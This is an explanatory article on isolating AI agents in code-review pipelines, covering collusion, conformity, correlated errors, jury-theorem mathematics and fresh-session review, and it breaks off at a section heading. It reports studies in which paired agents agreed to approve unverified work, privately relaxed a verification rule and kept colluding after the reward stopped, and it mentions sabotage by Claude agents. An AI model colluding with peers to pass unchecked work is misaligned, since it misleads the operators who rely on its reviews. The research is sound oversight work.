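# Information isolation between AI agents as a defence against collusion and shared errors

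## What does it mean to isolate AI agents in a review pipeline?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads some text, chooses an action such as editing a file or running a test, then reads the result and chooses again. Many organisations now connect several agents in a *pipeline*, a fixed arrangement in which some agents write, review, grade or combine the output of others. *Information isolation* means preventing each agent from reading certain facts about the work or about the other agents. The case for isolation is that three approvals are evidence that a piece of work is sound only if nobody arranged them, no reviewer copied another, and no common flaw produced all three.

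Software teams already rely on approvals of this sort. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. According to Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes and reviews about 90% of the code of the team behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

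A large language model (LLM) contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training and which normally stay the same afterwards. The *context* changes from task to task. It is everything an agent can read when it acts, including instructions, documents, messages and its own earlier output. From the context, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software picks one at random according to these probabilities. This is called sampling, and it means two runs can give different answers to the same question. *Copies* are separate runs of the same model, each with its own context and no shared memory. An LLM as judge is an LLM that grades another model's output in place of a human grader or an answer key.

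### One code change and five agents

Suppose an online shop wants a button that cancels an order and refunds the customer. One agent, the writer, receives the request and produces a code change. Three reviewer agents read the change, and each returns a verdict with reasons. A fifth agent, the combiner, reads the verdicts and adds the change to the shop's software if most reviewers approve. All three reviewers approve the change, even though it refunds a customer twice if they press the button twice.

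The Claude Code team uses a similar process with more layers. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how a second agent reviews each change in a fresh context before anyone formally proposes to merge it. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, verifiers vote on each finding, and a classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. These figures reflect the whole process, including automated tests and gradual release, so they don't measure the effect of the fresh context alone.

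The designer of the shop's pipeline can hide quite different things:

| What the designer hides | From whom | What the agent might otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's conversation: its instructions, attempts and stated reasons | Reviewers | Accept the writer's account instead of checking the code |
| The original request | Reviewers | Check only what the request mentions |
| Other verdicts | Reviewers | Follow the majority |
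| Identities: which model or role produced the work or a verdict | Reviewers, combiner | Favour a related model or defer to a senior one |
| The scoring rule by which the operator grades or rewards agents | Writer, reviewers | Work for the score instead of the task |
| Shared files and memory | All five | Leave messages, or imitate earlier runs |

Hiding the writer's conversation from a reviewer and hiding the original request are separate decisions, but it is easy to do both by accident. In *fresh-session review*, a run receives the finished work but not the conversation that produced it, and it may or may not receive the request. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared fresh-session review with review inside the original conversation. He conceded that his fresh sessions also lacked the request, so any difference between the two could come from losing the conversation or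 losing the request.

### How a faulty change wins three approvals

*Collusion* means agents acting together toward a goal their operators did not intend or have forbidden. In the shop, one reviewer might write in a shared notes file that approvals earn credit and rejections cause extra work. The other two might agree, and none of the three would test the button.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, give collusion a measurable form. Let F be the score of a joint outcome on the goal the operators intended. Some coalition of at least two agents departs from normal operation while everyone else's choices stay fixed. The coalition is Δ-collusive if

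F(normal outcome) − F(outcome with the coalition) ≥ Δ,

where Δ is some positive threshold. The formula captures damage and says little about how the damage came about: three reviewers who honestly missed the double refund would cause the same loss. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also have a model judge the agents' conversations. The two measures can come apart, since some agents planned to collude in their messages and then mostly acted properly.

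Collusion need not begin with an agreement. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) follows economists in distinguishing explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, where they do not, but warns that the line may blur for AI agents. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) saw both kinds begin. He had pairs of agents check each other's analysis of code under a rule that forbade approval without the partner's complete log. The logs ran to thousands of characters and the agents could send only 200 at a time, so obeying the rule meant rejecting everything, while the reward usually favoured approval. One Gemini agent proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". None of the 15 pairs of OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna that he analysed made an explicit agreement; one agent relaxed the rule in private, and its partner came to do the same. Cahyono regards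 this start as a reasonable adaptation to an impossible rule, but he was worried by how long it lasted.

*Conformity* occurs when an agent changes its answer because others gave a different one, regardless of which answer is better. Its motive is milder, but it can do as much harm. Here the third reviewer suspects the double refund but approves after seeing two approvals. To measure conformity, researchers let a model answer alone and then tell it that its peers unanimously chose something else. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that, averaged over 23 models with publicly available weights, a unanimous wrong group made a model drop its correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of factual questions without options. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found across four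 models that agreement among peers misled correct models much more easily than it corrected mistaken ones. Labels of authority pulled models toward the endorsed answer whether or not it was true.

Small models conform to their peers' wrong answers much more often than large ones. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) gave models seven peers and varied how many of them opposed the wrong answer. When none did, small models conformed 27.8% of the time and large models 7.1%. A single dissenting peer did not help the small models, which gave up the wrong answer only as the dissenters approached a majority. The strongest current models may well conform less than these averages suggest, and a code reviewer that is unsure can test the code, which a model answering a trivia question cannot do.

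The three reviewers could also miss the same fault without colluding or copying one another. For example, each could work alone but check only the path the request describes (one press, one refund). These would be *correlated errors*, mistakes that fall on the same items more often than independent mistakes would. Suppose each reviewer misses one fault in five. If the misses are independent, all three miss a given fault with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the reviewers always miss the same faults, the probability is 20%, twenty-five times as high, and the *effective number of votes* (the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel) drops from three to one.

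Real models lie somewhere between those extremes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Shared errors also make LLMs less reliable as judges. In the same study, using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because any mistake they shared with that model was marked correct.

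Three reviewers may all approve flawed work because they colluded, because one deferred to the majority, or because each missed the flaw while working alone. The step that combines their verdicts receives three approvals in every case, so counting votes cannot reveal the cause. Hiding the other verdicts would keep a reviewer from deferring to them, but it would not help reviewers who already work alone.

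### Messages, shared inputs and shared weights

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that two agents' decisions can become correlated only if information passes between the systems that determine them, through communication or a common cause. In a review pipeline, the common cause can be shared inputs, or it can be shared weights or training.

Communication needs a *channel*, meaning anything one agent can write or change and another can observe, whether or not anyone meant it for messages. A notes file, a list of verdicts and the name of a test file are all channels. Isolation works most directly on communication, because a designer can remove channels. A reviewer that sees no trace of other verdicts can't conform to them, and agents can't explicitly agree to collude without a channel. Nakamura and colleagues tested the opposite case by adding a private channel between two agents without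 instructing them to misbehave, and observed collusion across nineteen models. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also reports collusion, along with sabotage, in Anthropic's own experiments with groups of Claude agents.

Designers can remove only the channels they know about. This limit became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents used a message board in the incident at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. One channel also has to stay open, because the reviewers must read the code change, including any comments the writer has put in it.

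An agent's context includes its memory of its own past, and Cahyono's experiment shows that this memory can sustain collusion. After he stopped the reward and told the agents so, pairs that had learned to approve unverified work kept doing it in 56%, 100% and 97% of later rounds, depending on the model. When he stopped the reward and wiped both agents' memories, the approvals stopped in all 45 cases. Partial wipes were much less effective. He deleted the past chat, the private reflections or the reasons for past verdicts, and collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part. Even a full wipe leaves the incentive to collude in place. While the reward kept running, fresh pairs of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, were soon approving each other's unverified work in 79% of rounds.

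The most reliable fix in that experiment was to give the agents more information. Once Cahyono let them send complete logs, agents that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. The experiment covered only two agents in one game, but it suggests that more isolation is not always better, because limiting what one agent could see of another's work had caused the problem.

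Shared inputs are harder to remove. All three reviewers read the shop's request, which does not mention repeated presses. If they also read an out-of-date document stating that the payment service ignores duplicate refunds, even careful reviewers would reach the same wrong conclusion without communicating. A designer can reduce this overlap by giving one reviewer the request and another only the code, or by withholding the writer's tests, but some overlap will remain because every reviewer has to read the change.

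He can bring in evidence from elsewhere. Osmani recommends property tests, in which someone states a rule that must always hold and software generates thousands of inputs that try to break it. One standard rule is that doing an action twice has the same effect as doing it once, which the refund button violates. Osmani argues that the generated cases do not carry the bias of the agent that wrote the code. That seems right, but somebody still has to choose the rule, and if that agent chooses it, the rule can have the same blind spot as the code.

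Isolation cannot remove tendencies that agents share because they have the same weights. If three copies of a model tend to overlook repeated actions, they will tend to do so even when each has a clean context, because the tendency doesn't come from anything they read. Sampling adds some variation, but all the copies sample from the same learned probabilities. Training can also make models with different weights behave alike. Kim and colleagues found that two models' errors agreed more when the models had the same developer or architecture, and also when both models were more accurate, even if they came from different developers. Similarity can also help agents that are trying to coordinate, since copies may settle on the same *focal point*, an option that stands out so clearly that separate parties choose it without communicating.

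### Separating contexts and separating models

Human institutions have long used versions of these precautions. Under separation of duties, the clerk who orders goods may not also approve the payment, so fraud needs two people. In blind review, a journal hides the author's name from the referee, and often the referee's name from the author. According to Song, peer review, double-blind evaluation and independent auditing all derive their value from keeping the biases behind the work out of the verifier's judgment. Human organisations partly meet this condition automatically, because the clerk and the approver are different people with different histories, but two copies of a model share the same history even if the designer gives them different jobs.

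Song distinguishes several kinds of separation. With separate contexts, the reviewer does not see the conversation that produced the work. With separate models, the reviewer has different weights, typically from another developer. With separate roles, the reviewer is not subordinate to the writer and so has less reason to defer. Song's last condition is that the reviewer make a single pass with no memory of earlier rounds, because a second look in the same session starts from the conclusions of the first. Separate roles alone may achieve little. In Song's earlier pilot with a worker, a verifier and a director, the later agents could see the earlier conclusions and merely confirmed them, though he does not base his argument on that result.

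Song's data tentatively suggest that using a different model changes which problems a reviewer notices more than starting a fresh context does. He planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and measured the overlap between two reviews as the share of their combined findings that both made. Two fresh sessions of the same model overlapped by 52.2%. A fresh session and a review inside the original conversation overlapped by 59.9%, so changing the context did not visibly change which problems the model noticed. The overlap with models from other developers was lower, at 46.1% and 36.5%. Song rightly calls this descriptive support, because reviewers that find different numbers of errors will overlap less for that reason alone, and he could not check the same-model records against raw output.

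The pattern is reversed for collusion. Cahyono replaced one member of a colluding pair with a fresh agent of a different model and left the reward in place. The new pair colluded within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. The remaining agent still had its memory, and the new agent's different training did not stop it from learning to collude.

It therefore matters which kind of separation a team has. The Claude Code team's second reviewer gets a fresh context, but Claude is still both writer and reviewer. The 47% in Kerner's report is harder to interpret, because an agent that reviews "its own" code might be continuing the same conversation or starting a new session without access to the writer's reasoning.

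## How much is a panel's agreement worth when its members make the same mistakes?

The mathematical case for panels goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem. In the theorem, a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Every member is assumed to have the same probability of being right, this probability is above one half, and members' mistakes are independent. Then the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%.

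Panel members are independent only if learning that one is wrong does not change the chance that another is wrong. Isolating the members does not guarantee this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of a secret ballot, which stops voters from influencing one another but leaves them all with the same witness reports and the same concepts. If a witness is lying, many voters will be wrong together.

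Suppose nine judges are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are, which happens with probability

Σ (j = 5 to 9) C(9, j) × 0.7^j × 0.3^(9 − j) ≈ 0.90,

where C(9, j) is the number of ways to pick j judges out of nine. So nine mediocre judges make a fairly good panel.

Now suppose that on 15% of the items, all nine judges are wrong. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, so on the other 85% of items each must be right 0.70 / 0.85, or about 82%, of the time. If their mistakes on those items are independent, the majority gets 98.9% of them right, and its overall accuracy is 0.85 × 0.989, or about 84%. Adding judges could correct only the remaining 1.1% of those items, so no panel of this kind, however large, can exceed 85% accuracy.

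The effect on unanimous verdicts is much worse. When nine independent judges all agree, they are wrong about once in 2,000 times. The judges with shared failures are unanimously right on about 15% of items and unanimously wrong on another 15%, so their unanimous verdicts are right only about half the time. Their split verdicts are right about 99% of the time, because the judges don't split on the items that all of them get wrong.

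### The effective number of votes

A short calculation gives the effective number of votes. For each item, write 1 if a judge is wrong and 0 if the judge is right. Let v be the variance of one judge's record, and let r be the average correlation between the records of two judges. If the errors are unrelated, r is 0. If all the judges always err on the same items, r is 1. For k judges with equal variances, the variance of the average record is

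v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

For m independent judges it would be v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

As k grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/r. At a correlation of 0.4, a hundred judges carry 2.46 effective votes, and no panel of any size can carry more than 2.5. The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers, so a thousand interviews may be worth far fewer independent ones.

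The nine judges who fail together on 15% of items have a correlation of 0.41 and therefore 2.1 effective votes. Yet their majority is right 84% of the time, about as often as a majority of five independent judges would be. The formula describes variance, but a majority's accuracy also depends on how the errors are spread across items. For example, the judges on a third imaginary panel are always right on half of the items, but each is right only 40% of the time on the other half.

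| Each judge's chance of being right | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority of nine | Limit for a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every item | 0 | 9 | 90% | 100% |
| 0% on 15% of items, 82% on the rest | 0.41 | 2.1 | 84% | 85% |
| 40% on half of the items, 100% on the rest | 0.43 | 2.0 | 63% | 50% |

Each judge in the table is right 70% of the time. The last two panels have almost the same number of effective votes, but one panel's majority is right much more often than a single judge, and the other's is right less often. On items where each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

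Philosophers have found the same difficulty in Condorcet's premises. Independence can be restored by sorting items into groups, so that within each group the judges face identical shared influences and only their private mistakes differ. But some groups will contain misleading evidence, and the judges will usually be wrong about the items in them. Dietrich (2008) concluded that no reading of "probability" justifies both the independence and competence premises at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a version of the theorem with a weaker premise, which requires items on which judges are 60% accurate to be at least as common as items on which they are 40% accurate, and likewise for 70% and 30% and every other such pair. Larger panels are then still more accurate, but their accuracy need not approach 100%. The third panel violates even this premise, because it has no 60% items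 to balance its 40% items.

### Nine models and two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured these quantities for a panel of nine LLMs from seven model families, meaning groups of models from one developer. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the people's most common label. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel carried

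9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

Five of the models would on average have carried 1.96, and no number of similar models could have carried more than about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member on 71.8%. Kohli simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent mistakes, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. This is higher than the 90% in the worked example partly because there were three labels, so independent wrong votes often split between the two wrong labels. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

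Unanimity was still the best sign of a correct answer, unlike in the imaginary panel with shared failures. The models all agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% when they disagreed. But the 9.1% error rate on unanimous verdicts is far higher than the 0.02% that independent judges would have produced, and too high for a team to treat those verdicts as practically certain.

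One possible explanation is that some items are harder for everyone. To test this, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human labellers disagreed, and simulated independent judges within each group. Differences in difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall with three groups and 13.5% with ten, and never for more than about a third across the study's three sets of sentences. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation dropped from 0.391 to 0.06. This is good evidence that the models share something beyond a general tendency to fail on hard items, although human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty because a sentence that people find easy may be hard for every language model.

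A more serious worry is that an answer counted as an "error" may be reasonable, because these are questions of interpretation and the most common human label isn't always the only sensible one. Of the 51 items that all nine models got "wrong", 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the people had given the panel's answer. Some of the panel's answers are surely interpretations that reasonable people share. The correlation of 0.391 therefore includes both shared mistakes and shared departures from majority opinion.

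Kohli also ran the panel on RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two responses and the correct choice is fixed. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44, and the nine models carried 1.99 effective votes. Their majority was right on 92.7% of the items, compared with 99.5% predicted for independent judges and 95.5% for the best single model. Ambiguous labels therefore can't explain the whole effect. The wording of the question and the randomness of sampling can't explain it either, since changing each made almost no difference on the sentence task. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

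By the same measure, ten human labels carried 5.8 effective votes. The comparison flatters people, because Kohli judged them against their own majority.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Kohli's panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now well behind the strongest models. But Kim and colleagues found that better models share more errors. Their 60% rate of agreement on wrong answers came from one public leaderboard. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

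On the smaller leaderboard, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy went with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement on errors, while having the same developer went with only 2.2 points more. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer or architecture mattered more than accuracy. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models which differ on the surface may be converging in their outputs. It is also possible that strong models fail mainly on questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, or on questions where the answer key is wrong and the models are right. Better models would still make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones would be those a second model is least likely to catch.

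This measure matters for votes with many options, because wrong votes spread across different answers cannot outvote the right one. When reviewers can only approve or reject, all wrong votes on an item are the same, so the relevant measure is how often reviewers are wrong on the same item.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm picks a language model at random and interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews, but with the real models about 20% got none. Some of that agreement is probably justified, since all the firms used the same job description and some applicants fit it badly. But an applicant whom one model underrates has much less chance of a second opinion than you would expect with 20 firms.

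Choosing models from different developers helps less than one would expect. In Kohli's panel, correlations were about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and averaged 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93 because the best models tended to fail on the same items.

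The benefit of using different models was clearer in a study at Amazon. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges whether a product's description supported a claim about it, for example that a laptop stand is silver. They made 21 judges by giving each of seven models three differently worded prompts. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between two prompts on the same model and 0.34 between two different models. Together, the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Panels of three judges were right 91.8% of the time on average when they used three models with one prompt each, and 89.9% when they used one model with three prompts.

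Running the same model again adds even less. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four approve-or-reject tasks, including code review. They assumed that each model forms a hidden score and approves if it exceeds a threshold, and they estimated the correlation between these scores. For repeated runs of one model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean 0.84, and a majority vote of three runs was barely better than one run. For openly available models from different families, the correlation was about 0.6, which would correspond to roughly 0.4 on Kohli's scale for judges that err half the time.

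That result bears directly on a pipeline whose reviewers are copies of one model. Three copies with clean contexts gave almost the same verdict, so isolating them protected little information. But the models in this experiment only gave a verdict. Chance affects the results more when reviewers search freely for problems, and Song's two fresh sessions of one model shared only about half of their findings.

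Correlations between judges' scores can also overstate how many errors the judges share. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) had 13 models score responses on three datasets and found average correlations of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.71 between the models' scores. Under the formula, these imply a ceiling of 1.4 to 2.0 effective judges. But judges who correctly recognise good responses will also give similar scores, so these correlations include agreement that nobody wants to remove. The study also recorded whether each judge came close to the reference score, which is a more useful measure. On this measure, the correlation between two judges was 0.45 to 0.53, and three judges still provided only about 1.5 effective votes.

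Whether a panel beats its best member remains disputed. Kohli's panel essentially tied with its best model on one set of sentences and lost by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points on the other two. The panel of Scarinci and colleagues was right 95.2% of the time, and its best judge 92.1%. Both panels had between two and three effective votes, but that number alone can't settle the question, because the table above shows that a majority with two effective votes can be more or less accurate than its members.

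The Amazon result is less secure than the three-point lead suggests. For 89% of the products, the reference label was simply the one that both the panel and the program that generated the data had given, with no human decision. A wrong majority vote counted as right whenever it matched the program's label. An expert who checked 400 of these labels overturned 12, none of them among the 100 on which all judges had agreed. From this, Scarinci and colleagues estimated that about 2% of the final labels are wrong, which is not far below the panel's lead. In favour of panels, a team can use Kohli's best model only if it knows which model is best, and finding out requires correct labels, which a team using a panel may not have.

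### Programs written in isolation

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. Engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail independently, as separate machine parts often do when they wear out. Knight and Leveson tested this carefully in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

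Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

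Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates imply about 126 if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

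About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. With exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but rounding made their programs give the wrong answer in borderline cases. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. The students had made the same natural mistakes without any contact, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame.

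Their explanation for the large share of common faults is relevant to any pipeline that filters work before the final review. Compilers and tests may catch most of the slips that only one person makes and leave behind the misconceptions that many people have. The remaining mistakes would then look more correlated than the original ones. The same process could help explain why accurate language models share so many of their errors.

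A mathematical model by the researchers Eckhardt and Lee shows how isolation can be perfect and failures still dependent. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. Two people who work separately will both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the rate of joint failure that independence would predict. The second is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so two versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their programmers learned and worked separately. The correlations in the table's hypothetical panels likewise come from the variance of θ.

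This also helps to interpret Kohli's attempt to control for difficulty. In the model, difficulty is relative to the population of authors or judges. Human disagreement can predict difficulty for language models only if people and models find the same things hard, and the small share it explained suggests that they often don't.

If the two versions come from different populations, with failure probabilities θ₁ and θ₂, the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ₁ × θ₂. So in principle, different models could fail together less often than independent ones if each is strong where the other is weak. But Kohli, Scarinci and colleagues, and Li and Hai all measured positive correlations between model families, so present models on average fail together more often than independent ones would.

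Knight and Leveson argued that a multi-version system may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that multiple versions are useless. They also cautioned that their result came from one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, later added that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for systems that must almost never fail. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun to generate many versions of a program from one specification because language models have made each version so cheap to produce. A single model is probably a less diverse source of versions than the programmers of 1986 were.

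### Weights, thresholds and reasons

Kohli tried several alternatives to the majority vote, but they recovered little of the lost information. Across four sets of data, they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. One method estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without knowing the right answers. It scored 70.7% on the main data, against 72.0% for the majority vote. This isn't surprising, because the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, and judges who make the same errors often agree. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy gave 72.2%.

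A method that gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, but in another case it cut accuracy from 88.7% to 86.2%. A team using it would need enough labelled examples to estimate the correlation between every pair of judges' errors and to notice when the weights were reducing accuracy.

Acharya and colleagues addressed a different fault, in which a few judges fail badly, for example by giving every response the top score. One such judge can shift an average a long way. They instead used the geometric median, the point whose total distance to all the judges' scores is smallest. When they replaced 30% of the scores with random extremes, this reduced the typical error of one three-judge panel from about 1.45 to 1.18 points. Without such corruption, the geometric median was at most 6.4% worse than the average. It protects against a failing minority,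 but not against a mistake that most of the judges share.

Teams can also change how many approvals they require. If a faulty refund button would cost the shop far more than a delay to a sound one, the shop should require unanimous approval, even if the reviewers are independent. Li and Hai worked out how correlated errors change the best threshold. They fitted their model to half of the items in each task and tested the resulting rules on the other half. They measured loss by combining the good cases a rule rejected with the bad cases it accepted, under several assumptions about which mistake does more harm. The average loss was 60.25 for a simple majority and 52.50 for a threshold set using the harm from each mistake but assuming independent errors. Accounting for the correlations as well reduced it to 50.77.

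Measuring the correlations helped, but more than four-fifths of the improvement came from considering which mistake was worse, so a team without data on shared errors can still get most of the benefit.

No threshold removes the shared part of the error, however. In a simplified version of Li and Hai's model, where every judge is right with probability p and every pair of hidden scores has correlation ρ, the error rate of an unlimited majority is

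Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For judges who are right 70% of the time and a correlation of 0.6, this comes to about 25%. An endless supply of judges would reduce the error rate from 30% to 25%. The model also allows unanimous approval to be weak evidence, as in the worked example, if judges' errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones.

The remaining option is to examine the agents' reasoning instead of counting their votes. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) divided each agent's reasoning into steps and merged matching steps to form a tree that branches where the agents diverged. A separate model, the auditor, then read the shared steps before a branching point and the next few steps on each branch, and picked the branch with better support. The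 researchers trained the auditor on examples where the popular branch was not reliably correct, so that it would learn to judge the argument and ignore the number of supporters.

On four benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge, the auditor was on average about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, a vote always gave the wrong answer, while the auditor found the right one in 65% of cases on a set of school mathematics problems and 82% on a set of competition problems. However, it also overruled 3% of correct majorities on the school problems and 8% on the competition problems.

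All of these experiments used small models, and the strongest of them gained less than one point on the school problems because there was little left to correct. Current models can't be expected to improve as much as the weaker ones did. Still, the idea fits well with information isolation, because the agents can work without seeing each other's reasoning and the combiner can read all of it afterwards.

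The auditor needs a disagreement to examine. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it can do little if all the agents follow the same wrong reasoning or if none of them has found the right answer. In the shop's double-refund case, three reviewers who only considered a single press would give similar arguments for approval, and every rule in this section would accept the change.

For mistakes of that kind, Knight and Leveson pointed to hardware engineers, who do not assume that duplicate parts will fail independently. They look for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. The equivalent for a review pipeline would be to collect faults that every reviewer missed, find out what they have in common, and give one reviewer the job of checking for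 it. The shop could do this for repeated presses, but only after someone had discovered the first double refund some other way.

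## Does a reviewer find more errors when it cannot see how the work was produced?

Reviewing work in a fresh session is an easy way to isolate the reviewer, since the operator only has to withhold the writer's conversation. The evidence that it helps is mixed. A model grades its own code more accurately when the code appears in a new conversation, but in the main experiment that counted the errors reviewers found, a fresh session had no reliable advantage over a single review in the original session.

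### Why the conversation might get in the way

Suppose the model that wrote the refund button reviews it in the same session. Its context holds the request, several abandoned attempts, and an early remark that the payment service ignores duplicate refunds. That remark may act as an anchor, meaning that it influences later judgments too much. The model may also be lenient towards its own text. The context is also long. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) puts a typical production session at more than 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a fresh review at about 5,000. It cites research in which models made poor use of the middle of long texts and performed worse as their input grew.

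But the conversation also contains information a reviewer could use, such as what the customer asked for and which designs have already failed. A reviewer that cannot see the conversation may object to a deliberate choice.

A new session can help a reviewer only by removing text from its context, because a model doesn't rest between sessions. Song also rejects the comparison with an author who returns to a draft after a night's sleep.

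### Mistakes in a model's own turn

Chat software labels each piece of text as coming from the user or from the model. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models overlook a mistake because the label marks it as their own. He placed the same mistake (in the simplest case, that 1 + 1 is 3) either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and then let the model continue. He defined the *self-correction blind spot* as

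1 − (accuracy after a mistake in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same mistake in the user's message).

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's mistakes and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot across 14 models was 64.5%. The models evidently knew enough to correct many of these mistakes, because they corrected them when the mistakes seemed to come from someone else.

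This number probably overstates the problem for current reviewers. The 14 models were not reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one. Tsui attributes the difference to training, because ordinary training examples rarely show a writer noticing a mistake and correcting it. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

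Tsui had also planted the mistakes. When he instead presented errors that models had really made as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. He treats this as a minimum for the share of errors they knew enough to catch. But the models still missed roughly nine in ten real errors after he changed the label.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to code review. A model wrote a patch (a small code change) for a real software issue and rated how likely the patch was to be correct. It gave the rating in the same response, in its next turn, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared in the user's message. The new conversation still included the issue, but not the model's earlier turn.

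When GPT-5's patches were rated in a new conversation, those that passed their tests got higher ratings than those that failed in 99% of comparisons. This fell to 92% when the rating came in the turn after the patch, and to 89% when it came in the same response. The original conversation raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of passing ones, which made the ratings less useful for telling them apart. In a related test on patches with security flaws, reviewing in the original conversation made approval up to five times as likely.

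This is the best evidence for hiding the conversation. It also suggests that hiding the author's name is less important, at least for code. When Khullar and colleagues told a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch, its average rating usually moved by less than half a point out of ten. Extra reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. That fits poorly with Tsui's result for reasoning models, though grading a patch and continuing an answer are different tasks. But the conversations were very short, and a rating shows only whether a model judges a patch to be faulty, not whether it can find the fault.

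### Song's fresh-session experiment

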